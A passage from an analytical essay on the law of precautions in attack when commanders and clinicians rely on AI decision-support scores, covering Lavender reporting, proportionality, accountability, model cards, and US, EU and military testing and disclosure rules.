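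The duty continues after the commander has approved the strike. The attackers must cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If a drone shows children in the yard ten minutes before it, the officer has to report this and the commander has to decide again. Jensen notes that nobody can call back a shell or most missiles after firing. Article 57 also requires advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, the attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

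Some delegations at the conference that drafted the Protocol worried that the phrase "plan or decide" would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. A large majority still wanted one provision to cover every situation, including close combat, where a lieutenant may have to decide alone. The duty therefore applies to both the officer who recommends the strike and the commander who orders it.

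Several states with large or active armed forces have not ratified the Protocol, including the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey. Customary law, which consists of what states do and accept as binding, still applies to them. In a 2005 study, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) listed the main duties in Article 57 as custom, and Jensen treats the paragraph on precautions in attack as binding on all states. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, says more cautiously that the verification rule is probably custom in both civil wars and wars between states. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions but disputes some of the ICRC's conclusions about custom. Israel's Supreme Court applied customary law in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings and held that the army needs thoroughly verified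 information about a civilian's identity and activities before attacking him for taking part in the fighting.

### Feasible precautions and the reasonable commander

States usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf reads this to mean that a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops, or a greater chance that the target escapes.

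Suppose a new drone flight over the building would take forty minutes. If nothing suggests that anyone will move the weapons that day, the flight is feasible and the officer should ask for it. If a crew is about to fire rockets from the building at a town, the flight probably isn't feasible. Wolf adds that the two sides of the comparison need not be in proportion, as long as somebody considers both and decides which prevails, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Negligence courts also weigh the burden of a precaution, but the radiologist and her patient want the same result, while the people assessing the two families' safety are fighting a war in their neighbourhood.

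The leading case on hindsight concerns the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose army retreated through northern Norway in late 1944. He believed Soviet forces were close behind him, so his troops removed the population of Finnmark and burned their houses to leave the pursuers without shelter. The Soviet forces did not follow in strength, and the destruction turned out to be unnecessary. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge concerning this destruction, though it convicted him of other crimes. It held that he could honestly have concluded, on the facts as they appeared to him, that military necessity required the destruction.

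A 2003 judgment weakens the protection that the Rendulic ruling, read alone, might seem to give a commander who honestly trusted a bad score and asked nothing about it. In that judgment, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The tribunal judged proportionality by whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

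*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) likewise describes the reasonable commander as a trained and competent commander deciding under similar conditions. Such a commander may be wrong about the building, but would have noticed that the officer's latest picture was two days old and considered who might have moved in since.

### The stages of a machine-assisted attack

The software's score of 0.83 for the building was only one part of the process that led to the strike. Wolf divides the targeting process into stages and argues that the duty to verify applies to each, because sloppy work at one stage can undo careful work at another. In his example, the attackers establish beyond doubt that a factory is a military objective, then order the pilots to fly so high that they cannot tell it from similar civilian factories.

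| Stage | Possible error | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification: deciding which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets | The attackers treat a group of civilians as lawful targets | Proper legal analysis, as for an attack without software |
| Choosing a method of classification | The software marks more civilians than human analysts would | Compare the methods and use the more accurate one where the cost allows |
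| Choosing the features and the threshold | Many civilians have the same features as fighters | Measure how often the marks are wrong, choose better features, require a closer match |
| Classification: marking a particular person or object | The software malfunctions, or the operator approves a wrong mark | Correct the software; give trained operators enough time, rest and data |
| Identification and location | The attackers hit the wrong person or building, or a place the target has left | Require a closer match and check the location in another way |

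The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was a failure of identification. American planners meant to hit a Yugoslav supply agency but selected the wrong building.

Wolf's analysis mostly concerns the features software uses to identify targets. Sometimes software can look for what makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. More often it relies on what Wolf calls proxy features, which only tend to accompany what makes someone a lawful target. A uniform is a good proxy in a war between regular armies. Where fighters wear no uniform, developers combine many weak proxies, and the result is always a probability. In one of Wolf's invented examples, 90 per cent of the people who show all ten features are fighters, compared with 80 or 75 per cent of those who show nine.

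The choice of threshold determines how many civilians end up on the list. Wolf imagines a system in which 99 per cent of the people who show every feature are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every feature. If there are 1,000 fighters, a list of the people who show every feature contains 500 fighters and about 5 civilians. If the commander also accepts people who show only most of the features, and this adds 300 fighters but lowers the share of fighters on the list to 90 per cent, the list contains 800 fighters and about 89 civilians. More than one in five of the people added (84 of 384) are civilians, which a commander will miss by looking only at the overall figure of 90 per cent, which may sound tolerable.

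Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but no treaty puts a percentage on that doubt. Wolf proposes first measuring how often the system is wrong, because without that figure nobody can tell what a further precaution would be worth. Suppose a slower version of the software would halve the errors. If 20 of every 100 marks are wrong, it would spare 10 people. If only 1 is wrong, it would spare one person in every 200 marks, and the delay might outweigh that benefit. A state that has never measured the error rate is therefore in a weak position to argue that the slower version was not feasible.

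### Lavender and Where's Daddy

Wolf illustrates these stages with two Israeli systems that +972 Magazine described in April 2024, citing unnamed intelligence officers. He stresses that the facts are disputed and does not assume that Israel used the systems as reported.

According to the magazine, Lavender was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It analysed data on most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a fighter in either group. Its features reportedly included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Anyone rated above a threshold was added to a list of proposed targets. Where's Daddy reportedly tracked people on that list and alerted operators when they got home, and the air force then attacked them there.

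The magazine's sources also said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that a sample check had found about 10 per cent of its marks wrong. If both figures were right and the sample was representative, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. They describe the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and say that analysts verify each target independently.

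If the magazine's account is accurate, Wolf's scheme has clear weaknesses. The war displaced most of Gaza's population, so frequent changes of address would have become a much poorer sign of membership in an armed group. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built on and those it is used on. The reported human check was also very narrow. An operator confirmed only that the proposed target was male, on the assumption that the armed groups had no female operatives. This check would catch women whom the system marked by mistake, but not civilian men.

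Where's Daddy adds the risk that the man is not at home despite the alert, or that somebody else is carrying his phone. Even if the alert is correct, his family is likely to be there. Wolf points out that attacking people at home seems to maximise civilian harm, which brings in the duty to choose methods that minimise it.

The Israeli position that analysts verify targets as they would without the software is a serious reply to the criticism of the male-only check. It does not fully answer Wolf, who focuses on the precautions taken before a target reaches the analyst. Suppose analysts catch four out of five wrong nominations, whatever their source. If they receive 100 nominations and 5 are wrong, one mistake gets through. If software sends them 1,000 and 100 are wrong, 20 get through, even if the analysts work just as carefully.

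### Whether a human has to make the judgment

Verification concerns facts, such as whether the building contains weapons. Proportionality also requires someone to decide how much civilian harm is too much for a given military advantage. Dorsey argues that nobody can reduce this decision to a calculation, and that decision-support systems encourage commanders to try.

Dorsey's main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the American military introduced in 2011 and had dropped from its doctrine by 2018. A commander could approve a strike himself if the expected number of civilian deaths was below the cut-off, and had to ask a superior if it was above. The cut-off was meant to determine who approved a strike and did not change the legal test, but Dorsey fears that commanders come to treat it as the amount of harm the law allows. She cites a source in the +972 report who said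 that officers could bomb a Hamas member without special permission when 20 civilians would die as collateral damage. An initial estimate can also anchor a commander's judgment, so that one who first reads "12 deaths" stays close to 12 when new information suggests 30.

Whether expected civilian deaths are excessive depends on the target's military value as well as the number of deaths. Under a hypothetical cut-off of 20, a commander could approve a strike expected to kill 18 civilians but would have to refer one expected to kill 22. Yet the 18 deaths may be wildly excessive if the target is a nearly empty weapons store, and the 22 may not be excessive if the target is a headquarters directing an assault on a city.

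A score of 0.83 for a building expresses uncertainty, often more openly than a confident officer would, so Dorsey goes too far in writing that algorithmic systems cannot handle uncertainty or incomplete intelligence. Her stronger point is that civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Jensen quotes a related objection from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian. A learning system needs examples with precise labels, and the law leaves "excessive" vague, perhaps deliberately. Developers could train a system on commanders' past decisions, but it would learn what those commanders had accepted, whether or not it was lawful.

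Jensen himself disagrees, arguing that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without saying that a human has to carry it out. In his view, if a machine could apply the rules better than a person, civilians would be safer with the machine, and the law should demand the best possible application, whether by a person or a machine. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of applying the law but should not be an end in itself. States disagree. Greece and Germany have said that the law requires some human control over the selection and engagement of targets. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgments, and that the design of decision-support systems must enable them to do so.

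Jensen also uses an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot flies to a target she cannot see because of bad weather. She relies on the analysts and lawyers who approved it, on the aircraft's computer to determine when to release the bomb, and on the bomb's guidance system. She hasn't gathered any intelligence or done any legal analysis, but few people would call the attack unlawful for that reason. Ekelhof concludes that control over an attack is spread across many people.

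The example is persuasive about pilots, but it gives only limited support for relying on software. The pilot can rely on her briefing because other people have already verified the target and weighed the civilian harm. If those people had also relied on a score, nobody in the chain might have done either. Jensen's argument is also conditional, since he accepts that a state may not use an autonomous weapon that cannot apply the rules. He was writing about autonomous weapons, and he left open what future technology would be able to do.

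With decision support, a human makes the final decision, so the practical issue is how much of the analysis he may leave to the machine. The officer's software estimated whether the building was a weapons store, but not who was living there or how their lives compared with the value of the weapons. Even if Jensen is right that a machine may carry out the whole analysis, none had done so here, and the officer and the commander still had to do the rest.

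### Time pressure of one's own making

In the opening example, the commander wanted an answer within twenty minutes, and the reason for that deadline matters. The enemy may have imposed it, because a rocket crew was preparing to fire, or the attackers may have imposed it on themselves, because their headquarters had promised to hit fifty targets a day. Article 57 does not specify whether a self-imposed deadline reduces the precautions that count as feasible, and no leading judgment clearly settles the point.

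There is a respectable argument that speed affects which precautions are feasible, since feasibility depends on the circumstances at the time and includes military considerations. An army that attacks slowly may lose targets and soldiers. Wolf accepts that more time per nomination means fewer targets for the same number of operators, and he counts this as a military disadvantage. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of American doctrine under which AI is to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

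If any chosen pace counted as a circumstance limiting what is feasible, a state could make verification infeasible simply by buying faster software. Dorsey warns that target lists can become so long that people skip verification. Dorsey and Bo (2025) likewise argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that speed can distort human oversight of such systems.

The better reading is that the people who set the pace have to justify it under the same rule. Article 57 binds those who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, and its duty of constant care covers the whole operation. Wolf quotes a committee of the Yugoslavia tribunal that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign and said a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. A commander can set up such a system only before the twenty minutes begin.

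Suppose ten analysts work eight hours a day and need twenty minutes for a proper check, so they can check 240 nominations a day. If the software produces 480, the headquarters can find ten more analysts, raise the threshold, leave half the list for tomorrow, or cut each check to ten minutes. The ten-minute check is lawful only if the military disadvantage of the other options would outweigh the civilian lives they would save, and someone at the headquarters should be able to explain why. The officer at the screen, by contrast, may have done all he could in the time he had, like a radiologist whose hospital gives her two minutes per scan. But if the deadline leaves him in real doubt about the building, he should say so and not recommend the strike.

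### The American rule on human judgment

The US Department of Defense's policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official account, adds that the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

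The provision does not require a person to approve each shot. In 2018 the United States told other governments that "appropriate" was a flexible term, because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander can satisfy the provision by deciding where and for how long a defensive system may fire at incoming missiles, without selecting each target.

It is also doubtful that the provision covers the officer's software. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons to include functions that find possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank them, provided that the operator selects the target. The directive therefore covers software that does this as part of a weapon. But it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and a program that sends a list of buildings to a headquarters most naturally falls under that exclusion. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis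 by the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that this requires an updated definition.

The definition may soon change. As of March 2026, the latest version dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending on 24 July and called for tighter definitions.

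The targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine is about future systems. The directive is only a policy, and the customary duty to take feasible precautions applies to an attack that begins with a computer-generated list, whether or not the directive covers it.

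### Why careless reliance is seldom a war crime

If investigators find that the officer should have asked for a new picture, and that one was available, his state has broken its duty to take feasible precautions. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state that is party to the conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation "if the case demands", even without proof that the officer meant any harm.

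The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally attack civilians or civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. It does not list failure to take precautions as a war crime. The officer believed that he was recommending a strike on a weapons store, so he did not intend to attack a home. A mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means that the required intent or knowledge was missing. The mistake doesn't have to be reasonable, although a court may refuse to believe that anyone really made a very foolish one.

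Some courts accept recklessness, which means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. In the Galić case, the judges held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians but negligence was not. When an officer relies on software, the difference between recklessness and negligence often depends on what the officer knew about the software's errors.

| The officer's conduct | Breach by the state | War crime by the officer |
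|---|---|---|
| Made every feasible check, but the software was wrong | Probably not | No |
| Never asked about the error rate or the date of the picture | Probably | No, though he may face military discipline |
| Knew that many nominations were wrong and approved this one unread | Yes | Possibly, where recklessness is enough; doubtful under the Rome Statute |
| Knew that the building was only a home | Yes | Yes |

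The officer has an unfortunate incentive not to read the error figures, because ignorance may protect him in a way it would not protect the radiologist. He may be reckless if he reads the figures and then approves nominations unchecked, but he is probably only negligent if he never looks at the figures.

Command responsibility does not close the gap either. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty if he should have known that his forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard resembles negligence, but the commander is guilty only if someone under his command committed a crime. If the officer made an honest mistake, he committed no such crime, and the software cannot commit one.

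In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a building that the Taliban had occupied. The coordinates led the aircraft's systems to an open field, so the crew searched nearby for a building that matched the description and chose the hospital. The American investigation found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but that this was not a war crime because nobody knew they were attacking a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced a criminal trial.

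Jensen believes there is no accountability gap, because Article 57 covers everyone who plans or decides on an attack, and he extends responsibility to those who develop and approve the weapon. This spreads the duty more widely, but a criminal court must still find the same intent. His better argument comes from the legal scholar Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative accountability, meaning inquiries, sanctions and reforms within the armed forces. These measures don't require criminal intent, and they can apply to the person who set the threshold or the pace as well as the officer at the screen. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty through simple neglect. All of this depends on a state being willing to investigate its own forces.

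## What test and training records contain and who must supply them

A targeting officer can find out how often his software is wrong only if someone has measured and recorded its errors and sent the results to his headquarters. A radiologist depends in the same way on her hospital and the software's vendor. Both need a training record, which documents the data and methods developers used to build the system, and a test record, which documents how the system performed, on which cases and under which conditions.

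Developers often condense both records into a model card, a summary of a page or two. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) so that readers could see what a system was for and how well it performed for different groups of people.

### What a good record contains

| Item | What the radiologist can learn from it | What the targeting officer can learn from it |
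|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Whether the developers meant the software for patients like hers, and as a check on her reading or a substitute for it | Whether they meant it to nominate targets or only to suggest places for analysts to examine |
| Source and date of training data | Whether the scans came from recent scanners and from hospitals like hers | Whether the data came from this war, an earlier one or an exercise |
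| Labelling method | Whether "tumour" meant a biopsy result or a doctor's opinion | Whether "weapons store" meant that soldiers found weapons or that an analyst suspected them |
| Population or terrain covered | Whether the data included her patient's age group and other lung diseases | Whether the data included crowded towns as well as open country |
| Test design | Whether the test used scans from hospitals that supplied no training data | Whether the test included old pictures, bad weather and an enemy who uses decoys |
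| Results by subgroup | How often the software mistakes scars for tumours | How often it mistakes homes for weapons stores |
| Threshold | How many false alarms the hospital accepted in order to miss fewer tumours | How many homes the headquarters accepted on its list in order to miss fewer stores |
| Known failures | Which kinds of spot deserve a second look | Which kinds of building deserve one |
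| Version | Whether the test results belong to the software on her screen | Whether they belong to the software on his |
| Monitoring after release | Whether the software has become less accurate since the test | Whether anyone has compared nominations with what the buildings really contained |

A single entry in these records could have changed either decision in the opening examples. Suppose the radiologist's record showed that the training scans came from two hospitals where few patients had old tuberculosis scars. Her own hospital treats many such patients, so she would have had a specific reason to doubt a score of 0.83 for a spot that looked like a scar. The officer's record might have shown that the developers tested the software only on pictures less than six hours old. His picture was two days old, so the test would have been poor evidence that the software was right about this building.

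The labelling method is easy to overlook. If the developers relied on doctors' opinions, a tumour that every doctor missed is in the data as a healthy scan, and software that also misses it is scored as correct. Biopsy results are more reliable, but doctors order biopsies mainly for spots that already look suspicious. Military labels can be circular. If a unit records a building as a weapons store because the software flagged it, and nobody inspects the rubble, developers may train the next version on the last version's mistakes.

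Armies also have trouble getting realistic training data in peacetime. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study from a University of Copenhagen research centre, report that private companies received plans and orders from Danish military exercises and are using them to develop software that drafts such documents quickly. Exercise material is a sensible place to start, but exercises rarely involve real civilians fleeing through the area, and an officer who uses the software in a war should know what data it was trained on.

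Entries on known failures are useful only if they are specific. The entry "gives high scores to calcified scars in the upper lungs" would lead the radiologist to look again at such a scar, whereas "performance may vary between patients" is true of every system.

Monitoring can reveal things that no test before release could. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on medical AI, describes records from a Medicare pilot in six American states, where AI helps decide whether the programme will pay for a treatment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. They show that in the pilot's first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests,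 and the approval rate rose to 84 per cent after human review.

The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not approved. The AI was not necessarily wrong about all of them, since software that passes doubtful requests to a person may be working as designed. Someone would have to check the individual requests to find out, but nobody would know to do so without the monitoring figures.

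### The American disclosure rule and its removal

A United States rule known as HTI-1 requires developers to disclose much of this information, but it ends on 28 December 2026. Since January 2025, developers have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply with certified electronic health record software. One example is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies the software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes.

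According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the attributes include the tool's output, its intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of its training and test data. Developers also had to disclose who funded the tool and whether it used data on patients' demographic or social circumstances. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from an innovation institute at Duke University, offers a template that any developer may use for free. The California Attorney General (2026) compared such disclosures to a nutrition label.

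In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the requirement and gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2025). Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened a source attribute, or that the rule had improved care. In 2024 it had estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis tools could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now believed these benefits were not appearing. Developers also complained that the rule did not apply to other technology companies with similar products.

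The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, but extending the rule would resolve it just as well as abolishing it would. The evidence that nobody read the attributes is weak. The rule had been in force for less than a year, and ONC relied partly on a letter from the developers' trade association, whose members bore the cost. A hospital committee that read the attributes before buying a sepsis tool would probably have left no public record of doing so.

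Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the label at the bedside, but argues that its real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the label requirement, and some made the same point. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians also objected that they would have to vet the software themselves.

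ONC finalized its HTI-5 rule on 28 October 2026. The rule removes all the source-attribute requirements and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools (Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they write the 31 attributes into each purchase agreement and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a rural clinic with one supplier may have to accept whatever document it gets. Developers still have some other duties, and National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises them to check their obligations under contracts, nondiscrimination law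 and, for some products, FDA rules.

### Medical devices and the gaps in their published records

The end of the ONC rule makes little difference to the radiologist if her hospital bought its lung software separately. The rule covered tools that came with certified health record software, whereas software that analyses medical images normally falls under the FDA's medical device rules.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers describe a device's training and test data, its performance in different groups of patients and its known limitations. The draft included an example of a model card. Guidance does not bind manufacturers as a regulation would. The agency also publishes a short summary of most of the devices it clears.

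Researchers have found these summaries very incomplete. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6 per cent gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the test, and 81.6 per cent did not give their ages. Fewer than half gave detailed results. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries for 1,012 devices on how much they disclosed, and the average was 3.3 out of 17.

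Published records in Europe were little better. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products sold there. The median product's documentation contained 29.1 per cent of the information sought, and the best contained 60.9 per cent. Some of the most serious gaps were in information about training data.

These studies show that a radiologist who looks up her hospital's software online will probably not find out whether it was tested on patients like hers. She would have to ask the hospital, which may have to ask the manufacturer. The studies measured only what manufacturers and regulators published, so they can't show what a manufacturer gave the FDA in confidence or would send a customer who asked.

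### The European Union's two documents

The European Union's AI Act separates the full record from the document that reaches the user. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. An annex to the Act lists the contents, including the system's intended purpose and version, the origin of the training data, the labelling method, the test results and the plan for monitoring after release. The documentation covers nearly every item in a good record, but it is mainly for the authorities.

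Article 13 deals with the instructions for use, which go to the hospital. They must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the arrangements for human oversight, the foreseeable circumstances in which the system could cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The provider must include information about the training and test data only where it is relevant and appropriate, so the radiologist's hospital may receive the accuracy figure without learning who decided which scans showed a tumour.

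Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article of July 2026, an amending law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, hospitals have to rely on the documentation required by existing medical device law, which was not written for learning systems.

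The Act would not entitle the targeting officer to test or training records at any date, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army can still adopt civilian standards voluntarily. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that the Danish armed forces assess new AI command systems against the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a self-assessment checklist for developers.

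### Article 36 reviews and the dispute over decision support

The military counterpart of device approval is the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out the review itself and does not have to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

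It is unclear whether a decision-support system needs such a review, because the officer's software does not fire weapons and a spreadsheet of enemy positions has never counted as a weapon. Trabucco and Larsen discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska to decide based on the system's effect on the use of force. She considers whether the system could make it harder for a state to obey the law of armed conflict, whether it is integral to military decisions, whether it supplies intelligence that a commander can act on directly, and whether it contributes to harm on the battlefield.

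The officer's software would meet all these criteria because a commander can order a strike based on its list, while a program that schedules winter boot deliveries would not. Many systems are harder to classify, such as one that only highlights unusual movements on a map. Klonowska distinguishes between presenting information and supplying something to act on, but a commander in a hurry may act on a highlighted truck.

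Trabucco and Larsen reply that she overlooks the extensive testing and evaluation an army does before it buys any system, including one that learns. They suggest that armies could add a legal review designed for software that isn't a weapon. They accept that without a formal weapons review the system may get less scrutiny under the law of armed conflict.

That missing scrutiny could matter a great deal. Suppose an army's contract requires the software to find 95 per cent of weapons stores in a test area. The supplier can meet the target by setting a low threshold that also wrongly flags hundreds of homes. An acquisition officer might accept the software because it meets the contract, but a lawyer would want to know how many homes it flagged and whether the analysts would have time to check them. If the army made these legal checks part of purchasing, it would matter less whether they were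 called an Article 36 review.

A single review at the time of purchase is also inadequate for software that changes every few months. Trabucco and Larsen note that some states have already changed their slow purchasing procedures to keep up with AI development. Faster purchasing may get better software to the officer sooner, but it leaves less time to discover faults, such as mistaking homes for weapons stores.

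### American testing rules and the people who carry them out

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets more specific testing requirements than Article 36. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must undergo rigorous hardware and software checks, then realistic tests under operational conditions. The tests must show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. If a system's behaviour changes, for instance through further machine learning, the developers must test it again. Commanders and operators must also have training and procedures that let them understand what the system can and cannot do.

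A test that followed these rules would provide much of what the officer needs, including results for decoys and for the current version. But the directive probably does not cover a program that only sends a list of buildings to a headquarters. Other Pentagon rules on testing and acquisition may still apply, though they address autonomous functions less directly.

Testing also requires staff. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently oversees realistic tests of major weapons and reports on them to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from about 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and to end its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

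The armed services still run their own tests after the cut. But a service that wants a system quickly has a reason to accept an optimistic test report, and the independent office now has about half as many people to challenge it. This weakens Trabucco and Larsen's reply to Klonowska in the case of the United States, because ordinary purchasing tests can replace a legal review only if the testers have the time and independence to do them properly.

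### How information gets lost on the way to the user

Even a thorough record may never reach the radiologist or the officer. A manufacturer can treat its training data as a trade secret, especially if it paid hospitals for the scans. It could often protect its methods and still disclose how many patients the data included, when their scans were made and how doctors labelled them, which would be more useful to the radiologist than the software's code.

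Military secrecy is harder to overcome. Trabucco and Larsen describe Palantir's AIP for Defense, a system that can generate targeting options for a commander to approve. They found no public information on the data sources or legal rules behind those options. An army that buys the system may know more than the public, but the officer may still lack clearance for the intelligence behind a target nomination. His headquarters could still tell him that the phone data is four days old and that the software has performed badly in this district, without telling him how the data was obtained.

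Summaries also lose information, especially when they give a percentage without the numbers behind it. Suppose a test uses 1,000 buildings, of which 50 are weapons stores. A program that labels all 1,000 as harmless is right 95 per cent of the time but finds none of the weapons stores. An officer who reads only "95 per cent accurate" cannot distinguish that program from a good one. He needs to know how many weapons stores and how many other buildings were in the test, and how many of each the program got wrong.

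Software updates can make an accurate test record misleading. A hospital may have approved version 3 based on a test in which it marked 5 per cent of healthy scans. If version 4 marks 12 per cent, the old report is still correct about version 3, but the hospital no longer uses that version. In the United States, the FDA can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance. The manufacturer can then release updates within the plan without a new application. This gets improvements to patients faster, but the radiologist then depends on a notice of the change and on someone in the hospital reading it.

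### Whether the user has to read the record herself

It is unreasonable to expect a radiologist to study a technical file of several hundred pages before reading a scan, just as she doesn't inspect the laboratory's calibration records before acting on a potassium level. Medicine depends on this division of labour, and so does a military headquarters, where no single officer could check every source of intelligence.

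Institutions can also judge some parts of the record better than individuals can. A hospital committee with a statistician can check whether the test was sound, the labels were reliable and the threshold suits the hospital's patients. The radiologist can reasonably rely on the committee's conclusion if it did this competently. If the committee approved the software without looking at a test report, the hospital may be negligent, but the radiologist is not careless merely for assuming that her employer had checked it properly.

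The hospital committee that approves the software cannot know which patients a clinician will see. It may have approved the software for adults, but only the clinician can notice that a particular scan belongs to a fourteen-year-old. She therefore needs the entries that can conflict with the facts of a case: the intended use, the patients in the test, the known failures, and roughly how many of the software's alarms are false at the hospital's threshold. These fit on one page, and if the hospital has given her that page, she will have difficulty justifying not having read it.

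The same division works for the officer, but he may be unable to get the page. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard of a reasonable commander, but do not specify how much is enough. At the least, he needs to know how old the data can be before the test results stop applying, and which kinds of building the software gets wrong.

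The law judges an officer on the information reasonably available to him, so he can hardly be blamed for not reading a report above his clearance. His state has a much weaker excuse. If its testers knew that the software often mistook homes for weapons stores, and its rules kept that finding from everyone who used its target list, the state had the information and failed to take the simple precaution of passing it on.

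## What a test result supports about a single decision

A test record describes how software performed on many cases, while the radiologist and the officer each have to decide about one. Suppose the radiologist reads in her one-page summary that the software marks 90 per cent of tumours and leaves 95 per cent of healthy scans unmarked. The probability that a box on her screen contains a tumour could be 15 per cent, though she might conclude from the summary that it is at least 90 per cent.

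### From sensitivity to predictive value

Sensitivity is how often a test marks cases that have a condition, here 90 per cent. Specificity is how often it leaves cases without the condition unmarked, here 95 per cent. To judge how far to trust a box, the radiologist also needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of marked cases that have the condition. It depends on prevalence, which is how common the condition is among the people tested.

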